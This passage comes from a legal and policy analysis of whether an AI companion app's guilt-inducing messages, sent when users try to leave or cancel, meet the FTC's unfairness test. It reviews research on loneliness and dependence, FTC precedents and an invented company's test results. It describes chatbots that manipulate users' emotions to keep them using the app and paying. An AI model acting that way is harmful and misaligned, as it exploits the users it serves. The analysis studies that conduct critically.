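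A quasi-experiment tries to estimate a product's effect without assigning people to use it, usually by comparing users with similar non-users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises one by Yuan and colleagues, who tracked social media posts over time and interviewed users. Several kinds of distressed or otherwise adverse expression increased among companion users. In interviews, users also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. This design controls for differences that researchers can observe, but a bereavement or break-up that a user never posted about could lead them both to download a companion and to write sadder posts. Sadder posts also do not establish that a user has a clinical disorder.

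Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. US surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Regulators, however, need to know how many people are affected. Emotional conversations are concentrated among a small number of users, so a low share of messages could conceal a group with serious difficulties.

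### Looking for overreliance in transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues published a taxonomy in November 2026 that lists 14 behaviours in users' writing that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. After excluding pure role-play, they applied it to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and a harm connected to the chatbot appeared in 12 (10.5%).

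The first figure should not be read as the share of users who are dependent, because the most frequent behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and plenty of people do both without any trouble. The two behaviours closest to emotional dependence were compulsive return to the chatbot, which appeared once, and suggesting that one no longer needed to talk to other people, which five users did. Some of the harms were fairly mild or came from a bad reply, as when a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it asked for his name.

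The researchers also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None met it for compulsive return or not needing other people, for which the models had almost no examples. A company that relied on such a detector could therefore miss the users who matter most to a regulator. The models would also raise more false alarms in practice, because a fifth of the messages in the test sets showed the behaviour being tested, and most of these behaviours are much rarer in real conversations.

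Even so, the taxonomy is useful for finding conversations that a person should read. The behaviours were heavily concentrated, with five transcripts containing 61% of the user messages that the coders flagged.

### Evidence that companions help

The strongest experiments in favour of companions come partly from the team behind the farewell study. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, two of his co-authors on that study and Stefano Puntoni, includes an experiment comparing people who talked to a companion with a control group. Immediately afterwards, the companion group scored 25.6 on loneliness and the control group 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers asked about loneliness only at the end so that the question would not influence the conversation.

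That is twice the effect on social satisfaction in the flattery trial, but it was measured minutes after one conversation. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the experiments also found temporary relief over a week. Companions did better than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. People felt less lonely largely because they felt heard.

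A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) found no such benefit after two weeks. The 296 first-semester students spent a few minutes a day either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison was slightly unfair to the chatbot, because the students had briefly met their texting partners in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

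These findings are compatible because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models similarly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month and did not carry over into general wellbeing.

A trial of Flourish, the wellness app that produced no manipulative farewells in the 2025 audit, found a longer-lasting benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes the six-week randomised trial, which took place at several US institutions. Students used the app's AI coach to check in on their emotions, learn some psychology and apply it. By the end, their emotional and general wellbeing was better than that of students who did not receive the app. Since the comparison group got no substitute, some of the gain may come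 from taking part and expecting to improve. The app is also more like a coach than a friend or partner.

The evidence on older people is too limited for firm conclusions. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three small trials, some of which may have used robots, with 190 participants in total. The average effect favoured the technology by 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a very large benefit to a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which those who received an AI care robot improved more than the control group on isolation, loneliness and depression. But a robot's physical presence may help in ways that a phone app cannot.

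Users often speak positively about AI companions. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationship with an AI partner had done them good. One said it made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication, and another relied on his companion between therapy sessions. A regulator shouldn't dismiss such accounts, but they don't rule out dependence. One participant preferred AI relationships to human ones because AI "is always positive", and that preference could be a source of comfort or the start of a problem.

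### What the scales measure

Researchers use the word "dependence" for quite different things. The table compares four measures with the two parts of emotional dependence.

| Measure | What it records | Difficulty cutting back | Displacement of other parts of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence scale, Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot | Partly | No |
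| Problematic use scale, Fang and colleagues | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | Yes | Partly |
| Dependency pattern, Kirk and colleagues | Growing sadness when chats end while enjoyment falls | No | No |
| Overreliance taxonomy, Nguyen and colleagues | 14 behaviours visible in transcripts | One behaviour, found once | One behaviour, found in five transcripts |

A person could score high on one of these scales and low on another. Reliance on a chatbot for work also complicates measurement. In Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy users who discussed non-personal topics scored higher on emotional dependence than heavy users who chose their own topics. Another scale, the LLM-D12, is designed to address this problem by measuring dependency for tasks separately from dependency on the relationship.

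Averages can also hide a problem that affects few people. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 1.45 out of 5 on emotional dependence after the first week, so most of them were near the bottom of the scale. Suppose a practice pushes an extra 0.4% of users over a threshold, as in the invented app's test, and each of them scores two points higher. The average would rise by 0.008 points, too little for a trial of a thousand people to detect. The company's test found the effect because it included a huge number of users and counted those above a threshold. A court will want to know who set that threshold and whether people above it struggle to stop.

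### Choice, time and rare outcomes

Random assignment avoids the problem that lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion, but it creates another by giving chatbots to people who may not want them. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

The effects of AI support seem to depend on whether people choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which 332 of 487 participants chose to talk to an AI, but 149 of those 332 ended up with a human. Some who wanted a human got an AI. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, though it shifted people's later preferences even when they had not. Trials that assign chatbots to people may therefore understate both how much companions help those who want them and how attached those people become.

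The trials are also short. The longest chatbot trial described here lasted six weeks, about half as long as the invented company's test. Someone who starts using a chatbot for a four-week study has little reason to try to cut back, so these trials can't show who would try and fail.

Severe outcomes are a matter of numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

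n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the difference between the invented app's rates of 1.6% and 2.0% would take about 17,300 people per group. Kirk and colleagues had around 400 for each version of their model. If a practice doubled the rate of some acute crisis from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group, and no ethics committee would let researchers wait for the crises to happen. The absence of suicides or psychotic episodes from these trials is therefore no evidence that companions never contribute to them. Evidence about whether they do has to come from company logs and individual cases, and it is hard to prove what caused a single event.

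### Adults, minors and people who are already unwell

The trials described here recruited adults or university students, so they provide little evidence about children. Surveys show that minors use chatbots for similar purposes. Nguyen and colleagues cite figures showing that 16% of US teenagers use them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These are much lower than the survey figure of 52% for regular companion use, probably because that survey defined a companion more broadly. None of these figures measures whether the teenagers are better or worse off.

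The evidence on people with existing problems is mostly indirect. Fang and colleagues found that participants with strong attachment tendencies were more likely to end the month lonely, and that those who had used companion apps before were more dependent, but both findings are correlations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not do more damage to people with weaker social ties. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review that grades the evidence, treats dependency-like use as documented in some subgroups, with no estimate of how often companions cause it in the population. It rates the evidence for short-term symptom relief as stronger, but only for structured therapy chatbots, so a company can't use that evidence to support a companion that plays a jealous boyfriend.

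| Group | Evidence of harm | Evidence of benefit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Warmer chatbots increase attachment over four weeks, with no average loss of mental health. Over a year, sustained companion use goes with slightly lower wellbeing, but the cause is unclear. | Companions relieve loneliness right after a conversation and, temporarily, over a week. One wellness app improved students' wellbeing over six weeks. | The chatbot trials last six weeks at most and are too small to detect rare harm. |
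| Minors | Lawsuits allege severe crises. The trials described here did not study children. | Surveys show that teenagers seek support from chatbots, but not whether it helps them. | Results for adults may not apply. |
| People already unwell | Studies document dependency-like use in some subgroups, but not how often companions cause it. | Some users say that a companion supports their treatment. Structured therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term. | Therapy chatbots are a different product, and crises are too rare for trials. |

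## The FTC test, first part: is psychological harm a substantial injury?

A regulator who challenges the guilt-inducing messages as an unfair practice must next prove that they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury. Congress didn't define that phrase, so lawyers still rely on the FTC's 1980 letter to the two senators. The FTC wrote the letter with furnace salesmen and debt collectors in mind, and gave emotional harm a limited role in it.

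### The 1980 statement on emotional harm

The FTC wrote that a substantial injury is financial "in most cases", as when sellers coerce people into buying things they don't want. One company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. "Unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify, and the FTC gave the example of a company that gave away razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. But "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will "not ordinarily make a practice unfair", and the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms".

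The FTC's example of emotional impact is an advert that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. A user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit a chatbot differs from a viewer who disliked an advert, and a regulator can fairly say that the FTC was not thinking of anything like dependence. A company would answer that the sentence covers every "subjective" harm and that offence is only one example.

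Two footnotes leave some room for counting psychological harm as a substantial injury. In the first, the FTC says an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". In the second, it says emotional effects "might possibly be considered" in an extreme case, "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated". This second exception adds little, because a regulator who can demonstrate tangible injury hardly needs the emotional effects. Yet the FTC compared such a case to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors, which harm people mainly by upsetting them. The comparison helps a regulator whose case also involves unwanted pressure, although Congress banned the calls in a separate statute.

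When Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994, it left out the sentence on emotional impact and the footnotes. But in a 1993 report, quoted in the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), a Senate committee wrote that emotional and subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair". The committee dropped "ordinarily" and added "alone", which weakens a case based only on emotional harm but helps one that also involves another kind of harm. Committee reports are not law, but judges use them to interpret statutes.

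### Emotional harm in court

The FTC's best precedent is its case against Accusearch, whose website sold people's phone records without their consent from 2003 to 2006. A stalker could buy a list of the numbers a victim had called. The FTC sued, and a federal judge in Wyoming ruled for it without a trial. According to the FTC (2008), the judge found that stalkers and abusers had endangered some people, that others had paid to change phone companies or secure their accounts, and that the emotional harms were "substantial and real".

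So a court has counted emotional harm under the unfairness test in a contested case. But it counted that harm together with physical danger and expense, and did not have to decide whether distress alone would have been enough. The appeal did not settle that question. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, Hartz (2009) noted for the Tenth Circuit that the company had not challenged the FTC's analysis of the three elements, and he upheld the judgment on other points.

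The FTC went further in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory. An employee's file-sharing program had exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A data-security firm downloaded the file, but the FTC had no evidence that any criminal did so or that any patient suffered identity theft. An administrative law judge dismissed the case for lack of injury. In 2016 the commissioners unanimously reversed him, holding that disclosing sensitive medical information without authorisation is "in and of itself" a substantial injury. By the same reasoning, dependence on an AI companion might be a substantial injury even if it has no further consequences.

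LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the FTC's order during its appeal, and in November 2016 three judges agreed. They doubted that the statute could reasonably be read to include intangible harms like these, and they quoted both the 1980 sentence and the Senate report. The ruling was preliminary, since LabMD had to show only a serious legal question and a risk of irreparable harm to itself. In the final judgment, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's conduct was unfair, then struck down the order because of its wording. The Eleventh Circuit has therefore never decided whether intangible harm counts.

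Tjoflat also wrote that substantial injury is not enough by itself, because the FTC must find its standard of unfairness in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. Hartz had taken a looser view, that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. These views are compatible because a practice may offend a legal principle without breaking a specific law. A careful regulator would name the principle. Tjoflat thought the principle behind the LabMD case was negligence, which would also fit a case against a company that learned from its own test that its messages harmed people and kept sending them.

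The FTC's position has weakened since then. In 2016, even the judges who doubted its reading accepted that the *Chevron* doctrine required them to defer to it if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court would now decide for itself what "substantial injury" means.

### Settlements and the Snap referral

In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of unfairly leaving live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers. The FTC alleged that strangers had bullied, threatened and harassed them and exposed them to traumatic subjects such as suicide. In July 2024 it accused NGL Labs of unfairly marketing an anonymous messaging app to minors despite knowing that people used such apps for bullying. The alleged injuries in both complaints were largely psychological, so the FTC had evidently become more willing to plead emotional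 harm, at least when the victims were minors.

Both companies settled. Epic agreed to pay $275 million in that case, but the penalty was for breaking children's privacy rules, not for the distress. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to under-18s. No judge ruled on whether the alleged harm was a substantial injury, so the next company can argue that it was not. Causation ought to be simpler to prove in a companion case, because the messages come from the company's own product, whereas other users did the bullying in these two cases.

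The case closest to AI companions never led to a public complaint. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), issued on 16 January, announced that the FTC had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned "risks and harms" to young users from My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. The FTC voted three to none to issue the statement, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak absent.

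In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected that the FTC's complaint about Snap's AI chatbot misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed the complaint, which it does not appear to have done. He became the FTC's chairman four days after his statement. Snap said the complaint "fails to identify any tangible harm", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*.

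It is unclear how much Ferguson's objection concerned injury. He had voted for the NGL case six months earlier, so he presumably did not reject all claims of emotional harm. His point about speech would apply to a companion case even if the FTC proved the injury. A challenge to one kind of message, sent when a user tries to leave, would be easier to defend than a challenge to a chatbot's conversation in general.

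| Case | Harm alleged or found | Outcome | Ruling on emotional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusearch | Stalking, expense and emotional harm | Litigated; the FTC won in court and on appeal | The trial judge counted it along with other injuries |
| LabMD | Exposure of medical information | Litigated; the FTC found a violation, but the appeals court struck down its order | The FTC accepted intangible injury; the appeals court expressed doubt but did not decide |
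| Epic Games | Bullying, threats and traumatic content | Settled | None |
| NGL Labs | Bullying of minors | Settled | None |
| Snap | Unspecified "risks and harms" to young users | Referred to the Justice Department; complaint not public | None |

### Rare but grave injuries

An injury can be substantial even if it happens to very few people. International Harvester made petrol tractors with the fuel tank in front of the driver. If someone removed the cap while the engine was hot, petrol could spray out and catch fire. In an initial decision printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984), the judge found that the company knew or should have known of this danger by 1963 but failed to warn customers adequately until 1980. Some of its engineers did not know such accidents could happen.

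On review, the commissioners counted one death and eleven burn injuries among about 1.3 million tractors, fewer than one casualty per 100,000 machines. They still found the injury substantial because very severe harm to a small number of people qualifies. They rejected the judge's further finding of deception and issued no order because the company had already started a programme to warn owners.

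A company with 2 million users therefore can't defeat an unfairness case just by showing that 99.9% of them are unharmed. But causation will be harder to prove in a chatbot case than in the tractor case, where it was clear what had burned the drivers.

### What "causes or is likely to cause" requires

In LabMD, the commissioners interpreted "likely" to include a low probability of injury if the potential injury was large. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in its 2016 order and did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. On that stricter reading, the FTC might have struggled to show that a tractor was "likely" to burn anybody, but it didn't have to because several people had already been burned.

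The regulator in the invented case should likewise rely on injuries that have already happened. The chance that three months of the messages will make any one user dependent is 1 in 250, which a court could well call low. But the test has already produced about 400 extra dependent people among the 100,000 who received the messages. If dependence counts as an injury, the FTC can plead that the practice "causes" it and avoid arguing over whether it is "likely".

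The FTC can rely on the company's own randomised comparison to prove causation. The margin of error on the 0.4-point difference is about 0.12 points either way, so chance is a poor explanation for it. However, the comparison cannot be used to identify the 400 people. About 1,600 of the 2,000 dependent users in the group that received the messages would probably have become dependent anyway, so the probability that the messages made the difference for any one of the 2,000 is about 20%, assuming that the messages did not protect anyone from dependence. A user who sued for damages would normally have to show a probability above 50%. The FTC has an easier task, because the statute refers to injury to "consumers" and does not require the agency to name them.

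The practice doesn't have to be the only cause either. Accusearch used outside researchers to obtain the phone records, and other people did the stalking, but the court still held that the company's sales caused substantial injury. The companion company can't win merely by pointing out that many of its users were lonely before they installed the app. Its stronger argument would be that people above the dependence threshold have suffered nothing serious.

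### Self-harm and death

Suicide and self-harm are plainly substantial injuries. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025), issued when the FTC approved its study of AI companions in September 2025, opens with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicidal thoughts had allegedly developed over a long series of conversations with ChatGPT. *International Harvester* suggests that a handful of such deaths could satisfy this part of the test, without any need to argue about emotional impact.

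The difficulty is proving causation. A suicide usually has several contributing causes, and a chat log shows what the person and the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. The evidence would be stronger if the same failure appeared in several people's logs, especially if the company had a safeguard that would have prevented it but left it switched off.

The hypothetical company's test was too small to detect a modest change in the rate of something as rare as suicide, so the regulator should leave suicide out of the complaint. Including an allegation without evidence would let the company focus its defense on the weakest part of the regulator's case.

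### A diagnosable worsening

If the messages caused depression or made an existing anxiety disorder worse, the FTC could plead a health risk. The 1980 statement does not limit health to the body. A diagnosis also makes the harm less "subjective", because a clinician applies published criteria and the illness may leave evidence such as prescriptions, therapy bills and days off work. Some of these are also financial injuries.

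There is little evidence for this kind of harm so far. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on emotional health after a month, even from chatbots designed to seek a relationship. The invented company's test measured only dependence, but a regulator could ask whether the company held any clinical data, or have psychologists assess a sample of users from both groups. The number of people harmed might not need to be large. If one in ten of the 8,000 extra dependent users had developed a depressive illness because of the messages, that would be 800 people, compared with 12 in the tractor case.

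Under a footnote to the 1980 statement, FTC action may be inappropriate where a health matter belongs mainly to another agency. A company that marketed its companion as a treatment might therefore argue that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, should handle the case. That argument would be weak for an app sold as a friend.

### Dependence on its own

The best argument for counting dependence as a substantial injury is that the harm is practical rather than emotional, even though the messages cause it through emotional pressure. Someone can feel perfectly happy while struggling to cut back on the app and letting it displace other parts of their life. Investigators can check whether a person tried to delete the app, came back to it, or stopped seeing friends. Dependence also affects thousands of people, and the FTC may add up even small harms. In LabMD, the commissioners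 accepted an injury with far less visible consequences. The invented company would also look odd calling dependence trivial after choosing to measure it.

However, it is not obvious what a dependent person has lost. If they have lost friends, sleep or money, a court may treat those losses as the injury and dependence only as their cause. If they have lost nothing, the Senate report's warning about emotional harm "alone" seems to apply. The Tech Justice Law Project's complaint about Replika has the same difficulty. The group says the complaint shows that design features "induce emotional dependence in users, resulting in consumer harm". On that wording, dependence causes the harm rather than being the harm itself.

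A company would also argue that people rely heavily on television, running and religion, and that the FTC could attack almost anything enjoyable if reliance were an injury. Requiring displacement answers much of this objection, since most keen runners still have friends and jobs. The lack of precedent remains a problem, because none of the cases above treated dependence as an injury. Enforcers also seem more comfortable alleging harm to children. According to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of "hurting children and deceiving adults".

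The argument for counting dependence is better in principle, but it would probably lose in court if the FTC pleaded only dependence. The judge would no longer have to defer to the FTC and could rely on the 1980 sentence and the Senate report, with no decision clearly pointing the other way. The FTC can improve its odds by pleading what dependence did to people. An allegation that 8,000 more users passed a threshold is weak. If interviews showed that many of them had tried to leave and failed, or had dropped out of a class or stopped visiting family, the FTC could plead those effects alongside the emotional harm.

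### Lost time and lost money

Lost time can be part of an injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit counted the time and effort people spent recovering money after fraudsters drew cheques on their accounts as part of the injury. A companion's messages take less time from each person. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who received an emotional-neglect message stayed 26 seconds longer than those who received a neutral goodbye. If that happened to every one of the invented app's users once a day for a month, each would lose 13 minutes, and together they would lose about 430,000 hours.

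A judge might reasonably question whether users mind losing 13 minutes a month to a chatbot they chose to install, even if the total seems large. The calculation also assumes that the effect of a single conversation would continue every day. Time spent is more useful as evidence of displacement among heavy users, if their extra hours came out of sleep or work.

Financial loss is a more familiar injury for the FTC. *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a post Atleson wrote as an FTC attorney, warns companies not to manipulate people through their attachment to a chatbot, for example by inducing them to pay for more services. It adds that a bot should not plead "not to be turned off" when a user tries to cancel a subscription. The invented app does something very similar. The post is non-binding staff guidance, but it shows how an FTC lawyer might connect emotional pressure to financial injury.

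The extra subscriptions do not automatically count as a financial injury, because the subscribers received the service they paid for and a company may keep customers by fair means, such as offering a discount to people who are about to cancel. The regulator has to show that the company kept these subscriptions by pressure and that the users did not want them. The test establishes that some users would have cancelled without the messages. Usage records could also show that some of them kept paying but hardly opened the app, or cancelled later and complained. The furnace company's customers also got something for their money, and the FTC still counted what they paid as an injury.

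### The invented app's injuries in numbers

Scaled up to the whole app, the company's test implies 8,000 more dependent users (0.004 × 2,000,000) and 20,000 more subscribers (0.01 × 2,000,000), who together pay $300,000 a month. This assumes that the people in the test were typical and that the company sends the messages to all 2 million users. If the company tested the messages only on new users, for example, the result might be wrong for people who have had a companion for years. With sampling error, the number of additional dependent users ranges from roughly 5,700 to 10,300. The range for additional subscribers depends on how many users subscribe in the first place, but at its widest it is about 11,000 to 29,000. The test covered three months of exposure, so it can't establish whether dependence would keep rising after that or level off.

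The financial loss is easier to plead because the company's billing records show who paid and for how long. The FTC would not need a psychologist to defend a threshold, and it could rely on the kind of injury that the 1980 statement puts first. A loss of $15 a month is small for each person, but the statement's footnote on small harms to many people covers it.

But a complaint about money alone would leave out most of what is wrong with the practice. The $300,000 a month comes to 15 cents per user, or $37.50 for each of the 8,000 extra dependent users. If becoming dependent is worse than losing $37.50 a month, as it surely is for someone who has stopped seeing friends, the psychological injury is larger than the financial one.

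The two injuries also affect partly different people. Even if all 8,000 extra dependent users were among the 20,000 extra subscribers, the messages would have kept 12,000 people paying without making them dependent. Some of the 8,000 may use the free version, and others would have kept subscribing without the messages, so the financial claim covers neither group.

The FTC should therefore plead the subscriptions and dependence as separate injuries, and support the claim of dependence with evidence of what users gave up. If the FTC relied only on the subscriptions, the company could offer refunds and argue that it should be allowed to keep sending the messages to people who don't pay.

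## The FTC test, second and third parts: could users avoid the harm, and do benefits outweigh it?

Even if a court accepts that dependence is a substantial injury, the FTC loses if users could reasonably have avoided it, or if the messages do more good than harm. The unwanted subscriptions were easier to prove as an injury than dependence, but it is harder to show that users couldn't reasonably avoid them, because every subscriber can see the $15 charge and cancel it.

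### When consumers can reasonably avoid an injury

In its 1980 statement, the FTC wrote that it normally relies on consumers to compare products and drop the bad ones. It did not want to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", but it would act when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. It conceded that people could in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product, but said this might cost too much to be practical.

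Courts have since made the idea more precise. From 1966 to 1975 Orkin, a pest control company, sold termite guarantees that customers could renew for the lifetime of a building at a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it began raising the fee by at least 40% on about 207,000 of these contracts. *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (Clark, 1988) upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair. The FTC had reasoned that consumers can avoid an injury if they can see it coming and have some way to prevent it, or if they know how to limit it afterwards.

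Orkin's customers could do neither. Nothing in their contracts suggested that the fee could increase. Orkin withdrew the increase for some customers who complained but did not tell the others that complaining might work. Switching was not a real alternative either, because Orkin produced no evidence that a competitor would have offered the same fixed fee.

In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit said that whether consumers could reasonably have avoided an injury depends on whether they had a "free and informed choice" (McKeown, 2010). Fraudsters had used Neovi's website to draw cheques on other people's accounts, and Neovi argued that the victims could have gone to their banks for reimbursement. The court held that the victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because some probably never noticed the withdrawals and the others had to spend time and money getting reimbursed.

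The FTC's cases on children's in-app purchases apply the same reasoning to software. Amazon charged parents for virtual goods that children bought in apps labelled "FREE". It argued that parents could have used parental controls or asked for refunds. According to Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges*, the court rejected both arguments because parents could not reasonably be expected to know about such charges. Apple settled a similar case in 2014 and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. It had not told customers that entering a password could let a child keep buying for 15 minutes.

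In all these cases people lacked information, whereas a companion's user knows about the guilt-inducing messages as soon as one arrives. The FTC would therefore also need precedents about pressure on people who can see what is happening. The 1980 statement cites the Arthur Murray dance studio, where teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract, and sellers who promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. But the FTC found "undue influence" hard to define, and said it would use this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

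### The company's defence

Nobody has to download a companion. The app tells users that it is an AI, and they can delete it in seconds. Amazon's charges were easy to miss, but each of these messages appears on the screen of an adult who can read it and close the app. De Freitas and colleagues recorded anger as one of the reactions in their farewell experiment, which suggests that some people recognise the pressure. In the company's test, 98% of the users who received the messages did not pass the dependence threshold.

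The company can use its comparison with television and religion again to argue that attachment doesn't take away a person's choice. If a court treated affection for a product as an obstacle to free choice, the businesses people like most would have the weakest defence.

The usual argument that users can't avoid the harm is that they know very little when they start and are already attached when they decide to stop. This is broadly true, but the argument is much more convincing at some moments than at others.

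### Sign-up, month three and the attempt to leave

At sign-up, the user knows that the companion is software, but not that it will send guilt-inducing messages or that these make dependence more likely. Only the company has the test results. *International Harvester* helps the FTC here. Ohlhausen (2015) points out in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* that tractor drivers could have avoided the burns by leaving the fuel cap on until the engine cooled. The commissioners still found that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, because drivers who didn't know of the danger had no reason to take the precaution. Telling users that a companion is an AI similarly doesn't warn them that its messages may make them dependent.

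The company could argue that the information would have changed little, since few people would refuse an app over a 1 in 250 risk from one of its features. That may be true, but users might have turned the messages off. If the app has no setting to do so, users lacked both the information and a way to act on it.

The FTC's case is weakest at month three, because by then the user has probably seen many of these messages and can judge whether the app is taking over their evenings. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed again after a year had given up chatbots. The FTC can answer that dependence develops gradually, with no monthly bill to draw attention to it. It can also cite a statement by two commissioners in the Apple case, who argued that Apple's silence was no more excusable because some customers might have worked out the 15-minute window for themselves.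 But a court may expect adults to notice that they feel worse after three months, since that is a change in their own lives rather than a detail of a company's billing system.

The message users see when they try to leave is itself an obstacle to leaving. In the company's test, such messages raised the share of users who kept paying. The Arthur Murray case is the nearest precedent, though an imperfect one because nobody physically stops the user from leaving. The company would argue that a discount also persuades some people to stay, but a discount gives customers something of value, while the message makes them feel responsible for hurting someone who does not exist. It is uncertain whether a judge would call that "coercive-like".

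Emotional dependence is partly defined by difficulty cutting back, so it would be circular for the FTC to use that difficulty as proof that users couldn't have avoided becoming dependent. The difficulty only shows that the injury is hard to limit once it has happened. To show that users couldn't have avoided it, the FTC has to rely on the earlier period, when they had no warning and were attached but not yet dependent. The company's test helps, because about 400 people crossed the threshold who would not have done so without the messages.

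The argument is therefore fairly strong for dependence, mainly because users lacked information that the company had. It is weaker for the subscriptions, because a subscriber knows the price and can cancel. The FTC would need to show that the messages reached people while they were trying to cancel, and preferably that some of them tried more than once.

### Gambling, tobacco and subscription traps

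Some people who start gambling freely find it hard to stop, and the same is true of companion use. The FTC has a precedent involving chance, which McKeown cites. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld its case against a company that sold sweets with an element of chance. But a gambler can count the money lost on each bet, while a companion user's losses are harder to see. The pressure on the companion user also comes from a simulated relationship, and the user may feel that the companion will be lonely if they leave.

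The timing argument fits tobacco better, since smokers choose their first cigarette before they depend on nicotine and later ones after. In 1964 the FTC adopted a rule that made it unfair or deceptive to sell cigarettes without disclosing their dangers on packets and in adverts. But nicotine acts chemically on the body, whereas how attached a user becomes to a companion depends on what it writes and on the user. The comparison also supports a weaker remedy than the FTC would want, because the rule required a warning and left cigarettes on sale. The FTC also adopted the rule under an older definition of unfairness, which gave more weight to morality and public policy.

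The closest comparison is a subscription trap, in which the seller deliberately makes cancelling difficult. An investigator can count the screens and phone calls a customer must get through to cancel a subscription, but a companion's cancel button may work perfectly and guilt may be the only obstacle. The harm can also go beyond lost money, because someone who leaves a companion after a year may have friendships to rebuild.

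### Adults, children and people in crisis

The argument that users could not avoid the harm is hardest to make for adults. Loneliness does not make them incapable of choosing an app, and treating every lonely adult like the cancer patients in the 1980 statement would be condescending and unconvincing. The FTC would do better to rely on what the company failed to tell users, because that argument applies to adults of ordinary resilience.

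For minors, much depends on what their parents could have done. Parents can restrict a phone and check an app's age rating. But they may never learn that their child has a companion, let alone what it writes, whereas in-app purchases appear on a bill. The Amazon ruling helps the FTC for now, but its reasoning could become less useful with time because the judge stressed that most consumers were unaware of in-app purchases when Amazon introduced them. After several years of lawsuits and news coverage, a company may argue that parents know about companions. The FTC would have to answer that knowing companions exist is different from knowing what a particular one does.

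The timing argument is weak for people in crisis, because a crisis can arise in a first conversation, before any attachment. They may instead be unable to weigh a warning when they most need it, and one they read at sign-up is unlikely to help. In the cancer patients' case, the FTC cited their susceptibility as one reason to ban the adverts outright instead of requiring fuller disclosure. But that case mainly involved deception, and the people targeted were easy to identify. Companion companies often cannot tell who is in crisis, so the FTC should challenge those that fail to respond to clear signals, such as a user writing about suicide.

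### Warnings, break reminders and exit tools

A company could try to make the harm avoidable by adding tools to the app. The tools' effect on the case depends on whether they give users a reason to expect the harm, a way to prevent it, or neither.

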